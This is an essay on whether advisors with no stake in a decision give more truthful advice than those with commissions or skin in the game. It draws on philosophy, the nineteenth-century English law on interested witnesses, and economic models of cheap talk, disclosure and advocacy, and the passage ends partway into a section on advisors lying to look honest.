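# Whether disinterested advisors are more truthful than interested ones

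## What does it mean for an advisor to have a stake?

An advisor is anyone who gives information or a recommendation to someone else who decides. Examples include a financial planner, a doctor who proposes an operation, an engineer who testifies in court, and an AI system that answers a question about a mortgage. People consult advisors because advisors know more than they do, so they often cannot check the advice. Courts, regulators and economists have therefore long asked what the advisor stands to gain. Some look for an advisor who neither gains nor loses from the decision, such as a salaried inspector. Others distrust such an advisor and prefer one who will suffer along with the client if the advice is bad.

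For example, a client has $100,000 to invest for 20 years and must choose between two funds. Both earn 5% a year before fees, but one charges 0.2% a year and the other 1.5%, so the money grows at 4.8% in the cheaper fund and 3.5% in the more expensive one. After 20 years, the cheaper fund is worth about $255,000 and the other about $199,000. The funds are otherwise identical, so good advice is to buy the cheaper one. The client will hear that advice only if the advisor finds out which fund is better and then says so.

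### What each stake gives the advisor reason to do

Suppose that the company behind the expensive fund pays the advisor a commission of $1,000 for each client who buys it. She then has a side stake, a gain from one decision that the client does not share. It gives her a reason to recommend the expensive fund whatever she believes about it. Her gain need not be proportionate to the client's loss; here she earns $1,000 and the client ends up $56,000 poorer. An advisor has a conflict of interest when a side stake gives her a reason to act against her duty to advise well. In practice, an advisor who earns commissions may also come to believe her own pitch. A side stake can also favor the right answer. If the cheap fund paid the $1,000, the client would get good advice, even though the advisor would have recommended the expensive fund for the same commission.

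If the advisor puts $100,000 of her own money into whichever fund the client picks, she has a shared stake, or skin in the game, because she gains and loses along with the client. A mistake will cost her the same $56,000, so she has reason both to look up the fees and to report them honestly. But the stake is seldom fully shared, since an advisor of 75 may not have 20 years to wait, and a rich one can easily absorb a loss that would ruin the client.

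An accuracy stake is a reward or penalty that depends on whether the advice proves right, whatever the client decides. For example, the advisor might predict that the cheap fund will be ahead after five years and agree to pay $1,000 if it is not. This gives her a reason to get that forecast right, but no added reason to look into anything else, such as whether the client should pay off a debt before investing. The terms of the payment also matter a lot, which is why forecasters have developed scoring rules that reward honest reports.

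Finally, the advisor may have none of these stakes. She may charge a flat $300 regardless of her advice or its outcome, or she may be a neighbor who charges nothing. An advisor without a side stake is disinterested, which does not mean uninterested or careless. The flat fee gives her no reason to favor either fund, but it also gives her no reason to check the fee tables.

Few advisors are quite so free, because they may have two further stakes that are easy to miss. One is the hope that the client will come back. In *Truth and truthfulness*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams (2002) recalls Adam Smith's baker, whom customers can trust because he wants their future business. This works when customers can judge one purchase before making the next. They know by evening whether the bread was good, but a client needs 20 years to find the expensive fund disappointing, and even then he sees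 only his $199,000 and not the $255,000 he might have had. Meanwhile, an advisor who hopes for more work has reason to be agreeable, and to approve of the expensive fund if the client already likes it.

An advisor can also have a stake in looking impartial. Suppose she takes no commission, but her client suspects that she does. She learns that the cheap fund is about to raise its fee to 2%, which makes the more expensive one the better buy. If she recommends it, the client may think she is earning a commission. In *Political Correctness* (2001), the economist Stephen Morris modeled an advisor who wants the same thing as the decision maker but still has a reason to lie, because she does not want him to think she is biased. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. This can happen even when, as in the repeated version of the model, she protects her reputation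 only so that her later advice will count. Morris's result is theoretical and does not show how often advisors behave this way, but it does show that removing a side stake such as a commission is not enough to guarantee honesty.

### Sincerity and accuracy

Truthfulness has two parts, which Williams calls Sincerity and Accuracy, and a stake can affect one without the other. A sincere person's words reveal what she believes, and an accurate person does her best to acquire true beliefs. Williams reaches the distinction by imagining a small society without writing whose members pool what they know, since each can sometimes see what the others cannot. The pool suffers if someone looks carelessly, or if someone looks well but keeps the news to himself, like a hunter who has found prey and wants it for his own family. The society therefore has to encourage both careful observation and candor.

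An advisor can be sincere but mistaken, or know the truth and misstate it. For example, an advisor who has always assumed that a higher fee buys better management, and has never compared the returns, may sincerely recommend the expensive fund and cost the client $56,000. Her colleague has compared the returns and knows that the cheap fund is better, but recommends the expensive one for the commission. The client loses the same amount either way, but the colleague needs a different contract, while the sincere advisor needs to spend an afternoon studying the fee tables. An advisor can even be both mistaken and insincere without harming the client. If she wrongly believes the expensive fund is better but is paid by the cheap fund, she will recommend the better fund against her own opinion.

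For this reason, a single good or bad result reveals little about the advisor. *Good Lies* (2019), an economic study of experts who misreport, adds that dishonesty makes incompetence harder to detect. If the client cannot assume the advisor said what she believed, he cannot tell whether a bad recommendation came from poor information or a wish to mislead.

Sincerity also requires more than not lying. In Williams's example, a woman who has been opening your mail tells you that someone has been opening it. Her statement is true, but you would be foolish to trust her again. An advisor does the same thing by saying that both funds earn 5% a year before fees without telling you the fees.

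Accuracy in Williams's sense is a matter of effort and method, which can still lead to a false belief. A review of his book *Truth and Truthfulness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a villager who shouts, on good evidence, that a bear is coming, when the shape is an enemy in a bear suit. The villager is sincere and careful, but wrong. Studies of advisors mostly measure the result, so "accuracy" here means believing and saying what is true, which takes skill and some luck as well as care.

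Williams also holds that sincerity is at bottom a kind of spontaneity, a disposition to come out with what one believes. Accuracy takes time and energy and sometimes involves danger, and he lists "mere laziness in checking one's investigations" among the things an accurate person must resist. People ordinarily have their own reason to make that effort, since they need true beliefs to get about in the world, while the benefit of their sincerity goes largely to others. But an advisor who will never buy either fund has no use for a true belief about the fees except to pass it on. She can say what she thinks without effort, but she would have to spend an afternoon making sure it is correct.

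### Speaking without caring whether it is true

When such an advisor has to answer anyway, he fits the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's (1988) description of the bullshitter in *On bullshit*. A liar must think he knows the truth, because he has to steer the listener away from it, whereas Frankfurt finds the essence of bullshit in "indifference to how things really are". What the bullshitter says may be true or false, and he may not intend to deceive anyone about the facts, but he deceives his listener by pretending that he is trying to report them.

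The neighbor has never looked at either fund, but when the client asks which to buy, she tells him to choose the more expensive one because "you get what you pay for." She has no money at stake and bears him no ill will. She hasn't lied, because she has no belief about the two funds to contradict. But she has presented a guess as knowledge, and it will cost him as much as the saleswoman's lie. It may also be harder to guard against, because a client can discount advice he knows earns a commission, but has no similar reason to discount the neighbor's.

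Frankfurt's speakers do usually want something. His Fourth of July orator talks about the nation's divinely guided founders because he wants the crowd to think him a patriot, and the neighbor may want to seem knowledgeable. These are stakes in how the speaker looks, and they exist whatever the client decides. Frankfurt also says that bullshit is unavoidable when someone has to talk without knowing what he is talking about. Advisors are in that position whenever clients expect an answer to every question.

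Frankfurt offered this as a conjecture. John Petrocelli, a psychologist at Wake Forest University, later tested it in two experiments, the first using questionnaires from 594 online participants (Poynter, 2018). The British Psychological Society reported that people bullshitted more when they felt obliged to give an opinion, and also when their audience knew little about the subject. Obligation had the stronger effect. Uninformed participants who felt they ought to have an opinion bullshitted a good deal even when they knew their listeners were better informed. Those who felt no such obligation bullshitted less when they risked being caught. The participants were online volunteers, not professional advisors, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Its direction is still bad for clients, who oblige advisors to answer by asking, and who ask because they know less.

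### Two rival expectations

The example supports two opposing expectations about the disinterested advisor. One is that her advice will be more truthful than that of someone with a commission to earn, because she has no reason to deceive. The other is that, since she also has no reason to take care, her advice will be less truthful than that of someone with money to lose.

The expectation of honesty concerns sincerity and the expectation of carelessness concerns accuracy, so both could be true of the same advisor. They conflict only over whether the advice is more reliable overall, which depends largely on how hard the question is. The two funds' fees are published, so an advisor with no stake needs little diligence to get the answer right, and a commission is a greater danger than carelessness. If the question were whether a house's foundations will hold, an honest opinion from someone who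 had not dug down to check them would be of little use.

*The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (Taleb and Sandis, 2014) gives the clearest statement of the case against advisors without a stake. It holds that anyone whose actions may harm others should have to bear some of the damage. Its model is the law of Hammurabi, some 3,800 years old, under which a builder was put to death if his house collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knows more about the foundations than any inspector can, so a penalty for collapse protects the owner better than inspection does. Taleb and Sandis use "skin in the game" broadly, to include the shared stake of a cook who eats his own food, the builder's penalty, and the future earnings that a surgeon loses after a visible mistake.

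Part of their argument is mathematical. They consider an operator who receives a fixed share of every gain, pays nothing toward any loss, and keeps the position until the first bad year. If good years come with probability *F*, the operator can expect *F*/(1 − *F*) of them before a bad one arrives. Expected pay is therefore

share × average gain in a good year × *F*/(1 − *F*).

The formula does not include the size of the loss. Suppose a fund gains $2 per $100 in 60% of years and loses $1 in the rest. The client earns $0.80 a year on average, and an operator with a 10% share of gains can expect a total of $0.30 before the first loss. Another fund gains $1 in 95% of years and loses $30 in the other 5%. Its client loses $0.55 a year on average, while the operator can expect a total of $1.90. An operator on these terms does best by making losses rare and large, and the long run of good years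 will make the fund look safe.

This is a strong argument against a lopsided stake, in which someone shares the gains but not the losses. It is weaker against an advisor on a flat fee, who shares neither. Taleb and Sandis's point about selection is the relevant one for her. Reckless drivers share the risks of the road, and crashes eventually take them off it. Forecasters without skill would likewise go bankrupt and stop misleading people if they had to bet on their own forecasts, but they rarely suffer for being wrong, so they carry on. Selection improves the advice available even if no individual advisor tries harder. But it requires results that arrive soon and aren't mostly due to luck, and a choice between funds that takes 20 years to play out provides very few such results.

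They advise clients to ignore what a forecaster thinks and ask what he has in his portfolio. That question is sensible for a large, ordinary fund, but it could backfire for a small company's shares. An owner who persuades others to buy may push up the price and sell to them, in which case his holding works as a side stake.

Taleb and Sandis say their rule is necessary but may not be sufficient. In a footnote, they cite work by the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate on overconfident chief executives who invest too much of their own money in the companies they run. These executives openly share the shareholders' losses and take more risk as a result.

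## Should a stake disqualify a witness or only lower the weight of the testimony?

Taleb and Sandis want speakers to have something to lose. English common law long took the opposite view of witnesses, who are a kind of advisor because they give information to a jury that then decides. Courts refused to hear anyone who stood to gain money, or avoid losing it, if the side that called him won. Parliament abandoned the rule in two steps, in 1843 and 1851, after a long argument over whether a stake should keep a witness out of court or only make the jury more skeptical of him.

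### Who counted as interested

The barrister Thomas Starkie, in *A Practical Treatise of the Law of Evidence* (third edition, 1842), explained the rule shortly before its repeal. A witness was incompetent, meaning the court would not hear him, if he had a direct and certain legal interest in the success of the side that called him. For example, someone who would have to contribute to the damages if the defendant lost could not testify for the defendant, however small his contribution. Love, friendship and hatred did not disqualify a witness. A father could testify for his son and a servant for his master, but husbands and wives could not testify for each other, because the law treated their interests as identical.

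Starkie thought human nature "too weak to be generally restrained by religious or moral obligations" when money was at stake. He admitted that excluding interested witnesses would silence some honest people, but expected that admitting them in general would do more harm. He also thought jurors would believe them too readily, because jurors bring their everyday level of trust into a courtroom, where the temptation to lie is much greater. In ordinary life people know something of a speaker's reputation and can make inquiries before they believe him, whereas jurors see a witness once and must decide soon afterwards.

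A witness could often become competent by giving up his interest, either by signing a release or by taking payment of what the parties owed him, so the court did not always lose his evidence. Starkie used this to defend disqualifying witnesses for a financial interest but not for affection, since a man cannot sign away his love for his brother.

### A shilling against an estate

On 8 March 1842 the House of Lords debated a bill by Lord Denman, the Lord Chief Justice, to let interested witnesses testify. According to Hansard, the published record of parliamentary debates, the Lord Chancellor gave the example of an old man with a large estate who goes to court. His only child, with whom he is on the best of terms, is almost certain to inherit property worth £20,000 or £30,000 a year, which is at least 400,000 shillings. The son may testify for his father, but a witness with a direct interest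 of one shilling may not.

Lord Brougham, a former Lord Chancellor, thought this understated the problem. He imagined a son who would inherit £50,000 a year within days or weeks from a father who was bedridden or insane. The son could give the evidence that secured the estate. Yet a distant relative with a legal right to the property after several other people had died could not testify, even though he would probably never receive a penny.

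The distinction made sense as property law, because the distant relative already holds a right, though a nearly worthless one, while the heir of a living man owns nothing yet. But the temptation to lie depends on what a person expects to gain, which is roughly the sum multiplied by the chance of getting it. Even if the son had only one chance in a hundred of inheriting £20,000 a year, his expectation would be worth £200 a year, 4,000 times the shilling that disqualified someone else.

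The Lord Chancellor found the same gap in insurance. In *Bent v. Baker*, a dozen insurers had signed one policy and the claimant sued one of them. The others could testify, even though the result affected their own chances of having to pay.

Starkie answered such complaints by arguing that nobody can say what sum is too small to corrupt a witness, so the law has to exclude every legal interest or none. He also argued that it cannot exclude everyone who might be partial, because motives weaken by degrees, with no natural cutoff. This is a fair defense of admitting a loving father while excluding a creditor, but a much weaker one of admitting the heir, whose motive is also money.

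The defense also assumes that judges could easily tell who had a legal interest, and the Lords who spoke in 1842 denied this. Denman said that almost every volume of law reports contained a dispute on the point. Lord Campbell, a former Attorney General, had seen courts overturn verdicts that satisfied everyone, because a judge had wrongly admitted or rejected a witness whose evidence made no difference. The arbitrary rule did not provide the certainty that was supposed to excuse it. Defining a stake by its legal form always carries this risk. A ban on commissions, for instance, would not cover an advisor whose employer promotes her for selling the expensive fund.

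### Bentham's case for hearing everyone

The philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham, in *Rationale of judicial evidence, specially applied to English practice* (1827), held that courts should exclude evidence only when the delay and expense of obtaining it would probably outweigh its value. By that rule, an interest in the verdict is not itself a ground for exclusion, because it adds neither delay nor expense. It is a reason to doubt the testimony, which the court can take into account after hearing the witness.

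Bentham, in *The Works, Volume VI*, calls excluding interested witnesses "a False Security against Deception" and argues that any motive can lead a person either to lie or to tell the truth. A merchant who will lose £100 if the verdict goes against him has a reason to lie only if the truth is against him. Even then, he may fear losing his good name or being prosecuted for perjury. A lie also does no harm unless the court believes it, and the court is wary of a witness whose interest is obvious.

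Instead of excluding witnesses with a stake, Bentham relied on cross-examination, contrary evidence, publicity, shame and punishment for false testimony. He preferred to give judges written advice on how to weigh such witnesses' testimony. He also wanted courts to record the cases in which they admitted suspicious evidence, which could have shown how often they relied on it.

Excluding interested witnesses harms the party who needs their evidence. People with money in a transaction are often its only witnesses. When the Commons passed Denman's bill in August 1843, the Solicitor-General complained, according to Hansard, that the existing law shut out interested witnesses just where their testimony was most desirable. He proposed to examine them and "trust the jury, after a cross-examination, to form a proper judgment."

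The Irish Statute Book's *Evidence Act, 1843* stopped courts from excluding a witness for having an interest in the case. It left in force the Wills Act of 1837, which removes the interest instead. A beneficiary who witnesses a will can still testify that the signature is genuine, but he loses his gift. This is neater than excluding the witness or discounting his testimony, but it works only when a court can cancel the stake, which it cannot do with, for example, a son's hope of inheriting.

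### The parties themselves

The 1843 Act did not let the plaintiff or the defendant testify, though they usually know the most about a dispute and have the most to gain by misreporting it. Campbell had defended this exception in 1842, even though he supported the rest of the bill. As an arbitrator he had sometimes questioned the parties, and he had always regretted it. He said their passions were inflamed and they stated whatever would serve them best. He also doubted that a jury could tell who was lying, because a sharp but guilty man might talk his way out of trouble and an innocent one might be too bewildered to explain the facts against him.

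Brougham replied in April 1851, when he introduced a bill to let the parties testify. In his speech, printed in Hansard, he argued that interest had been the only reason for excluding them, and that Parliament had already rejected that reason for everyone else. He said a party willing to lie could pay someone to lie for him. The hired witness would learn one part of the story and stick to it, whereas the party would have to answer questions about all of it in front of an opponent who had been there. Courts also already accepted written statements that parties swore in private with their lawyers' help, where nobody could cross-examine them.

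Brougham also cited results from the new county courts, which heard claims of up to £50. For four years these courts had allowed parties to testify, and they had tried more than 1.8 million cases. When a law reform society surveyed the judges, only one of the 46 thought the practice harmful. One judge counted 64 cases in which the defendant had disputed the entire claim, and defendants had won 27. Brougham took this as a sign that most of the defenses were honest.

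The survey is good evidence that the courts needed the parties' testimony, since the judges said they could not have done justice in a great many cases without it. It is weaker evidence that the parties told the truth, because judges would not have counted the lies they believed, and the number of defendants who won does not show how many deserved to. The Lord Chancellor remained doubtful because, in his experience, some witnesses could tell a falsehood "with all the grace of truth."

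Campbell had partly changed his mind because admitting other interested witnesses had worked so well. He was now ready to let a party be questioned by his opponent, but he still hesitated to let a party testify in his own favor. Parliament went further with the Irish Statute Book's *Evidence Act, 1851*, which made parties "competent and compellable", so a plaintiff could testify for himself and force the defendant to answer questions. The power to compel matters because a person has little reason to invent a fact that will cost him money. Starkie's treatise had already classed statements against the speaker's own interest as a special kind of evidence.

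English law still disqualified judges who had a financial interest. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside a Lord Chancellor's ruling in favor of a canal company because he owned shares in it, although nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. A jury can give less weight to an interested witness's testimony, but a judge's bias directly affects the decision.

### How much to discount

A century before these debates, the philosopher David Hume treated interest as a reason to give testimony less weight. In "Of Miracles", a chapter of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he argues that people believe testimony because in their experience it usually matches the facts, so they should believe it less in circumstances where it often doesn't. His grounds for suspicion include witnesses who contradict each other, who are few or of doubtful character, or who "have an interest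 in what they affirm." Hume's notion of interest is wider than Starkie's, since it covers a believer who knowingly repeats a false story for the sake of a holy cause. He also wants witnesses to have a stake in telling the truth, namely a reputation that they would lose if caught lying.

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a harder case, in which two experts disagree and the listener knows too little about the subject to judge who is right. Some philosophers hold that people may believe what they are told unless they have a reason not to, but Goldman points out that this doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other. He adds that facts about a speaker can make a large difference to whether he should be believed. If your eyes are closed and you hear someone describing passing cars, you may well believe him until you look and see that he is blindfolded. The blindfold is a reason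 to doubt his accuracy, and if you learned that he had been bribed, you would have reason to doubt his sincerity too.

Goldman lists the evidence available to such a listener, including the experts' arguments, the views of other experts, credentials, track records, and interests and biases. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends that policy makers ask about similar evidence. If two experts differ only in that one has a clear bias and the other has none, Goldman says the listener should trust the unbiased one more. He adds that an interest can distort what an expert sincerely believes, and a search for lies will miss that distortion. He also warns that a whole field may share a bias, in which case agreement among its members adds little.

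Some simple arithmetic shows what a correct discount requires. Suppose a jury must decide whether a tenant paid his rent, and starts out thinking it equally likely that he did or did not. A neutral witness who is right nine times out of ten says that he paid, which raises the probability to 90%. Now suppose the witness is instead the tenant's business partner, who would have to share the debt. He would say "paid" in 95% of the cases in which the tenant had paid, but also in 60% of those in which he had not. After hearing him say "paid", the jury should put the probability of payment at

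0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%.

If the partner says that the tenant did not pay, he is speaking against his own interest, and the probability of non-payment rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%. His testimony is then nearly as good as the neutral witness's. The old rule would have let the landlord call the partner to say this, because it barred a witness only from helping the side that his interest favored. But it would have excluded his testimony for the tenant, which is weaker but still useful. A neutral witness who never checked and only guesses leaves the jury at 50%, so he is less useful than the interested partner.

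To discount the partner's testimony correctly, the jury has to know which answer would benefit him, whether he could have seen the payment, and above all how often someone like him would say "paid" when it was false. That last figure depends on what he stands to gain, what he risks if caught, and how honest he is, so the jury can't estimate it just from knowing that he has a stake. The best guide would be a record of what people in his position said in cases where the truth later came out. Such records are rare for someone who testifies once in his life, but easier to compile for people who testify often, such as the experts whom parties still pay. The arithmetic treats the partner's habits as fixed, whereas economists' models of advice allow a speaker to change what he says once he expects the listener to discount it.

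### Trusting someone because of her interests

The political theorist Russell Hardin argues in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that an interest can be the reason to trust someone. On his account, we trust people who have their own reasons to take our interests seriously, usually because they want the relationship to continue. He calls this encapsulated interest, since the trusted person's interest includes ours. It requires more than a shared stake. An advisor who owns the same fund as her client gains when he gains, but she may have bought it for reasons that do not suit him. If her livelihood depends on keeping him as a client, she has reason to ask what he needs.

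Hardin tells a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* about a lieutenant colonel who secretly lends army money to a merchant between audits. The merchant always returns it, along with a gift. When the army replaces the colonel, he asks for the last loan back, but the merchant denies ever receiving any money from him. The merchant had been reliable only as long as he could expect another loan.

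According to Hardin, you have little reason to trust a stranger with no stake, because he has no reason to take trouble on your behalf. People still often look for such a stranger when two opponents have to rely on the same statement, as in a lawsuit. No witness can serve the interests of both sides when one side's gain is the other's loss. A father's concern for his son's interests gives the son an excellent reason to trust him, but it is also a reason for the jury to doubt his testimony. The statement should therefore come from someone who doesn't care which side wins.

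For a single client seeking private advice, by contrast, encapsulated interest is the better ground for trust when the work takes effort that he cannot check, the relationship is likely to last, and mistakes will come to light while the advisor still wants his business. Even then, their interests rarely match completely. *Living with Ignorance* examines experts whose economic, professional or personal interests only partly align with those of the people who rely on them, and the client of such an expert needs to know where their interests differ. A family doctor who hopes to keep a patient for 20 years has good reason to diagnose him carefully. But if the patient wants to know whether to change doctors, he would do better to ask a stranger, provided that the stranger reads his records.

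## When does an advisor gain by telling the truth?

The jury's calculation assumed that the tenant's partner would say "paid" just as often no matter how much the jury discounted his word. But a shrewder witness who knows that jurors halve every figure he gives them can double his figures, and jurors who expect this will discount him further. To find where this process settles, economists look for an equilibrium, in which neither the speaker nor the listener could do better by changing only their own strategy. An advisor is honest in equilibrium only if she would gain nothing by lying, or too little to outweigh her dislike of it.

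### Advice that the client cannot check

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of cheap talk in 1982. Cheap talk is advice that costs nothing to give and that the client cannot verify when he hears it. Suppose a client must decide what share of his savings to put into stocks. Only the advisor knows the right share, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The client wants to invest exactly that share. The advisor mostly wants what is good for him, but she earns a little on stocks, so she would like him to invest more than the right share by an amount *b*, and he knows this. Each judges a miss by the square of its distance from the share they prefer, so a miss of 20 percentage points is four times as bad as a miss of 10.

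Let *b* be 0.1, or 10 points. An advisor who knew that the right share was 50% would say 60% if her client believed any figure she gave. Once he learned to subtract 10 points, she would start saying 70%, and before long her exact figures would be useless to him.

Vaguer advice can survive. Suppose she says only "low" or "high", and "low" means that the right share is below some cutoff *c*. A client who hears "low" does best to invest the middle of that range, *c*/2, and one who hears "high" should invest (1 + *c*)/2. For both words to be credible, an advisor who knows that the right share is exactly *c* must be indifferent between them. She wants *c* + *b*, so this has to lie halfway between the two investments:

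*c* + *b* = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1 the cutoff is 30%, and the client invests 15% if the advisor says "low" and 65% if she says "high". An advisor who knows that the right share is 25% wants him to invest 35%. If she truthfully says "low", he will invest 20 points less than she wants. She still tells the truth, because if she said "high" he would invest 30 points more than she wants.

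She cannot credibly add a third word such as "medium". By the same reasoning about cutoffs, each range must be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, here 0.4. Even if the lowest range had no width, three ranges would take up 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, more than the 1 available. Three words become possible when *b* is below 1/12. When *b* reaches 1/4, the cutoff falls to zero, the advisor says "high" whatever she knows, and the client learns nothing.

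A small bias that the client knows about therefore makes the advice less precise but still useful. With no advice, he would invest 50% and miss the right share by 25 points on average. The two words reduce that to 14.5 points. The advisor also loses from the imprecision. If she could bind herself to report the exact figure, he would always invest 10 points less than she wanted, and the average squared miss from her preferred share would be 0.010. In the two-word equilibrium it is 0.041, so she would prefer to give up the ability to lie, even though she would use it if she kept it.

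The client would even do better to let her decide what to do with the money. She would overshoot by 10 points every time, giving a squared error of 0.010, compared with 0.031 when he hears her advice and decides himself.

These results assume that the client treats the advisor's words as meaningful. As Morris points out, every cheap-talk model also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the client ignores her advice and the advisor, knowing this, has no reason to say anything informative.

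### Evidence that the client can check

An advisor who has proof can hide it but cannot make it up. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart of one model's projected lifetime costs, including fuel. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman chose which chart to show.

Suppose a laboratory grades every furnace from 1 (worst) to 5, all five grades are equally common, and each seller can show or hide her certificate. If customers assumed that a hidden certificate was average, a 3, then sellers with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs. The certificates still hidden would average 2, so sellers with a 3 would show theirs too. Sellers with a 2 would follow, because otherwise customers would group them with the 1s. In the end, only sellers with a 1 would hide their certificates, and customers could infer the grade.

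These sellers disclose the truth purely out of self-interest, even though each wants the customer to think as highly of her furnace as possible. A bias that strong would have made cheap talk useless. It doesn't prevent disclosure here, because customers know its direction and can assume the worst when a seller shows them nothing.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts used this kind of reasoning to examine the conventional view that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the subject and the parties' preferences. The furnace buyer has to know that certificates exist and that sellers want to look good, and then has to work out, grade by grade, that a silent seller's furnace is a grade 1.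 A buyer who cannot do this may think the furnace is a grade 3. They also found that competition is not generally enough to protect such a buyer.

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains that an unsophisticated decision maker is more likely to receive the information when the parties have conflicting preferences. A rival shop would gladly mention that a competitor's furnace is rated 1. But two furnace shops have the same reason not to mention that a heat pump would suit the buyer's house better.

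Silence is also harder to interpret when an advisor may have nothing to show. Suppose the laboratory has tested only half of all furnaces, and customers cannot tell which. Sellers with a 1 or a 2 can now stay silent and pass for sellers who have no certificate. Customers should expect a silent seller's furnace to be about a 2.6, so sellers with a 3 or better still show their certificates. This hurts the sellers of untested furnaces, because those furnaces actually average a 3.

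Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, is more hopeful about an advisor who investigates in secret and can misreport only to a limited extent. In equilibrium, the client is as skeptical as possible and learns everything the advisor has discovered. But he has to stay that skeptical even toward an advisor he likes.

This reasoning does not apply to a disinterested advisor. She has no reason to hide a bad grade, so the client cannot conclude from her silence that the grade is bad, since she may never have looked at it.

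### Paying people to take sides

In the cases so far, the advisor already knew the answer. Usually she has to find it, and the client cannot see how hard she tried. Some economists argue that the client should then hire openly partisan advisors.

For example, a city council is deciding whether to raise its bus fare, cut it, or leave it alone. There may be evidence for raising it and evidence for cutting it. Looking for either kind takes $150 worth of work and has a one in four chance of success. If both kinds turn up, they cancel out and the council leaves the fare alone. The council can recognize good evidence but cannot write an enforceable contract to pay for it, so it can tie pay only to its decision.

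Suppose the council hires one neutral investigator and pays her if the fare changes in either direction. Her first search raises her chance of being paid from zero to 25%. Her second raises it only to 37.5%, because what she finds may cancel what she found before. To make the second search worth her while, the council has to promise her $1,200. She will then collect $450 on average for $300 worth of work.

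Suppose the council instead hires two advocates, and pays one if the fare goes up and the other if it goes down. Each wins when she finds evidence and her opponent does not, which happens 18.75% of the time. An $800 prize therefore pays each advocate $150 on average, just enough to cover her work, so the council gets the same two searches for an average of $300.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that pay tied to the decision reflects an advocate's performance better than a neutral investigator's. An unchanged fare may mean that the neutral investigator found nothing or that she found evidence on both sides, so her pay would be a poor guide to how hard she worked. If each search were more likely than not to succeed, no payment tied to the decision would persuade her to make both searches, because the second would be more likely to lose her the payment than to earn it.

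Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, applied an earlier version of the idea to courts and ministries. Nobody expects a defense attorney to be impartial, and a labor ministry defends wage earners while an industry ministry promotes industry. He noted that the difficulty with neutral investigators would disappear if the employer could pay directly for the information they collected. In the bus example, $600 for each finding would be enough to get one person to make both searches. But *Partisan Advocates* finds that there would still be a case for partisans, because they cost less to hire than impartial agents even when their pay can depend on the information they provide.

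Stephenson's *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* describes several drawbacks of advocates. They suppress useful information, may duplicate each other's work, and have a reason to distort or fabricate evidence. They also fail when a case requires two pieces of evidence that are useful only together. Suppose a legislature will adopt a new policy only if two separate studies both support it. If it assigns the studies to opposing advocates, neither will do hers, because each knows that her study cannot win alone and that her opponent has no reason to do the other one. A neutral researcher might well do both.

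Another problem arises when both advocates search at the same time. If one finds her evidence early, the other can only hope for a draw. Beniers and colleagues show that the employer then has to pay for draws to keep the other one working, and so pays more than the work costs. The overpayment is smaller if the advocates take turns, as when a spending ministry makes its case for a bigger budget and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut it. But taking turns either slows the decision or makes the search less thorough.

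In *Decision Rules and Information Provision*, Iossa and Palumbo (2002) compare a disinterested investigator who searches twice with two opposing parties who each search once. Suppose each search has a 50% chance of finding proof of the truth. The investigator reports whatever she finds, so the judge sees the proof 75% of the time. With the parties, he sees it only 50% of the time, because the party it would hurt withholds it. However, Iossa and Palumbo assume that the investigator searches as hard as the parties do, which Dewatripont and Tirole doubt.

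Iossa and Palumbo still think the parties are useful for monitoring the judge. A party who thinks the judge has abused his power can appeal, and the parties have more reason to look for his errors if they have been withholding evidence. Iossa and Palumbo therefore prefer evidence from the parties when the judge has wide discretion, and from a disinterested investigator when strict rules bind him. They find this pattern in antitrust cases. In America the parties control most of the fact-finding, while in Europe the Commission investigates under more detailed regulations.

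### Hiring someone who disagrees

An advisor may also work hard without reward, because she thinks the client is mistaken. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an advisor who wants the best decision, as the client does, but starts with a different opinion about what it is. She can hide evidence but not falsify it.

Suppose the client thinks he should put about 40% of his savings into stocks and the advisor thinks 60%. Suppose also that new evidence would deserve as much weight as either opinion, so each of them would move halfway toward it. The advisor expects the evidence to point to about 60%, which would bring the client up to 50%, so she has a good reason to look for it. An advisor who already agreed with the client would not expect the evidence to move him in either direction, so she would have less to gain from looking. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) prove a general version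 of this in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. Roughly, when two people start with different opinions, each expects better evidence to bring the other's opinion closer to their own.

If the evidence points to 30%, the client would move down to 35%, while the advisor, given the same evidence, would think 45% was right. She would rather leave him at 40%, so she says nothing. He knows she might do this, so when she brings him no evidence, he suspects she is hiding something and invests a little less than 40%. Che and Kartik call this effect prejudice. It gives her a second reason to work hard, since bringing him no evidence would push him further from her view.

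The client therefore gets more research from an advisor who disagrees with him, but sees less of what she finds. Che and Kartik conclude that he should choose someone who disagrees with him at least a little. An advisor who disagrees only slightly will hide almost nothing, but will still work noticeably harder because she wants to persuade him.

The benefit of hiring an advisor who disagrees with the client does not justify paying commissions. An advisor who shares the client's opinion but has a small stake in the decision will also hide unwelcome evidence. She has no reason to expect the evidence to favor her side, so she lacks the disagreeing advisor's motive to look for it. Che and Kartik find that the client need not gain from hiring her. A commission makes an advisor work harder mainly when she already believes in what she is selling.

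Their model also weakens the case for letting the advisor decide. An advisor who can invest the money as she sees fit doesn't have to overcome a client's suspicion, so she may do less research. Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2016), in *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, likewise find that asking an expert for advice may often work better than letting her decide. They also show that a client may make a more precise decision with a biased expert's advice than with information he gathers himself, even when the expert is no better at gathering it.

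### Lying to look honest

In all of these models, the client knows what the advisor wants. Morris found that when the client is unsure, even an unbiased advisor may lie to avoid looking biased.

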